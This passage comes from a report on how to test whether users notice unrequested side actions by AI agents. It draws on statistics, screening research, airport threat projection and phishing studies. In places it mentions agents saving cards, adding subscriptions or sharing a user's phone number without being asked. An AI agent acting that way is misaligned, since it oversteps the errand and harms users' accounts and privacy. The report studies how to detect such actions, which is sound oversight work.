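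### How many people a test needs

Suppose each person meets one seeded side action, and 40 per cent catch it with the first report and 60 per cent with the second. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5 per cent risk of finding one that doesn't exist. The number of people needed in each group is then

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

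where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two detection rates and *p̄* is their average. With rates of 0.4 and 0.6, the answer is about 97 people per group.

The three Magentic-UI studies and the AgentTrace test each had 12 participants. With 12 people per group and one item each, a study would have only about a one in six chance of detecting this difference, even though it is large enough to matter to a company. Those studies had a better chance because each person judged several runs and saw more than one display. But several judgements by one person provide less information than the same number by different people, since a careful person tends to be careful each time.

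With *k* seeded items per person and a correlation of *r* between one person's results, the number of people needed becomes

*n* × [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*] / *k*.

If each person saw four items and the correlation between one person's responses was 0.3, the required sample would fall from 97 people per group to about 46. If detection is closer to the 9 per cent that Li and colleagues found, researchers would need about 225 people per group to distinguish 9 per cent from 18 per cent with one item each.

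### Why people miss rare things more often

Planting a side action in every second run could save researchers time, but it would probably overstate how often users catch side actions. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the images did.

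When targets are rare, people seem to give up searching sooner and to want more evidence before deciding that something is a target. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people much more reluctant to report a target, shifting *c* by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but did not significantly affect their ability to tell targets from non-targets (*d′*). Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, which may mean that weaker results went unpublished and the true shift is smaller.

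A shift in *c* alone can make a good display look bad. With Display A, *d′* is 1.39 and users catch 40 per cent of side actions. If the rarity of side actions raised *c* by 0.5 and left *d′* unchanged, users would be just as able to tell the runs apart, but they would catch only 23 per cent of side actions. False alarms would fall from 5 to under 2 per cent.

 

Seeded side actions should therefore be about as rare as real ones, to the extent that the real rate is known. This is another reason for a test to last weeks. A user who gives the agent five errands a day for four weeks will generate 140 runs, and if 2 per cent of those contain a seeded side action, the user will see about three.

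Researchers should also wait until the end of the study to tell participants how they did. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies that gave feedback after every trial, probably because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Feedback can also make people more alert. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 28 per cent of silent defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing their first results. They fixed 12 of 24 defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the 1-of-11 figure, so it is weak evidence that alertness fades quickly.

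### False threats at airports

For years, airports have tested baggage screeners during real work with threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports the threat, the system reveals that it was fictional. The system also records the share of these images that each screener catches. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that under EU rules, screeners at many airports whose share falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

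The average hit rate at the airport they studied was 88 per cent. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95 per cent for baggage screeners. There is some reason to suspect that projected threats are easier to find than real ones, although the gap between these figures doesn't show it, because they come from different settings. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images. About a third (34 per cent) contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners could learn to spot the flaws instead of the threats. In the same way, users could learn to spot a seeded railcard by its slightly odd wording.

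Planted items can also change the performance they are supposed to measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10 per cent of the ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials with known targets and feedback raised the hit rate on the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 per cent. When there were two possible targets, people improved most on the one the researchers planted more often. Further experiments suggested that the added trials worked by making targets seem more common.

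A company might plant side actions to keep users alert, but planting unrequested subscriptions would probably do little to help users notice when an agent shares their phone number. The benefit is also uncertain outside the laboratory. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

### Fake phishing emails at work

Many employers send staff simulated phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. These tests resemble seeded side actions more closely than airport screening does, because staff receive the emails while doing something else.

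Anti-phishing training seems to change little. Ho and colleagues randomly assigned more than 19,500 employees to one of four kinds of training or to none. Over eight months, training reduced the average failure rate by only 2 per cent. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) found no significant effect on clicks or reports among 12,511 employees of a financial technology company, although the untrained group had only 462 people. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a 15-month study of about 14,000 employees, found some evidence that training people after they clicked made them more susceptible.

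*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analyses records of 17 fake-email campaigns at a university. Of the people who clicked on one fake email, 20 per cent also clicked on the next they received, compared with 9 per cent of those who hadn't clicked. Most of this gap reflected lasting differences between people, but clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The paper suggests that a mistake without consequences can embolden people. Training pages that urged people to report suspicious emails largely removed the effect.

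A message that reads "You missed a test item" may likewise teach an agent's user that missing things does no harm.

Phishing tests also show how much a result depends on the test items. Some of the emails Ho and colleagues used fooled 1 to 2 per cent of recipients, and others fooled more than 30 per cent. Rozema and Davis rated their emails for difficulty beforehand, and clicks rose from 7 per cent on the easy ones to 15 per cent on the hard ones. A company could make its agent's report look excellent by planting only blatant side actions, so a detection rate means little unless the company also publishes the planted actions and the results of a comparison group.

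### Planting side actions in a live product

Airport screeners know that their employer tests them with false threats, but someone who downloads an agent to book trains has not agreed to be tested. Seeding a real side action in a live product changes that person's accounts, and reporting a fictional one puts a false statement in a report they need to be accurate. If users learn that some entries are tests, they may also dismiss a real one.

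A panel of volunteers avoids most of these objections. Volunteers could agree in advance to occasional test items over several months, without knowing when the items will appear or what they will be. The company would have to rule out items that cost money, reach other people or disclose anything, and reverse the rest automatically. Volunteers who expect tests will probably be more watchful than other users, so their detection rate is best read as an upper estimate.

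People may also sensibly ignore harmless items. A volunteer who notices a new empty folder but does nothing about it will look the same in the data as one who never saw it. Fictional items, such as a railcard trial that exists only in the report, would give people a reason to react, but the company would have to reveal the truth as soon as the volunteer responded, or by the end of the day.

Companies can also learn from the side actions their agents take in real use. Complaints are the easiest source, but they come only from people who noticed and minded enough to write. How long a side action goes unnoticed is more informative. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examined 22 incidents in one working agent system and found that about 70 per cent were discovered by a person looking at the product as a user would. The collection favours problems that automated tests missed, so that share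 would be lower for failures in general. A follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), reports that discovery took between 13 hours and 60 days.

Undo rates are easy to record but hard to interpret. If 4 per cent of users delete a card the agent saved, the other 96 per cent may have missed it or may be glad to have it. Randomly assigning users to one of two reports removes much of this ambiguity. If 4 per cent delete the card after one report and 7 per cent after the other, and the agent behaved identically in both groups, the second report caused more people to act. Detecting that difference takes about 900 people per group, which is few for a popular product. The comparison also doesn't require planting side actions for users to find.

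To find out what the remaining users noticed, the company can ask a random sample of them a day later whether they knew the agent had saved their card, and offer to delete the card details. The question comes too late to prevent disclosures like sharing the phone number, but the answers give a direct estimate of how many people missed a real side action, and the people in the sample who missed it find out.
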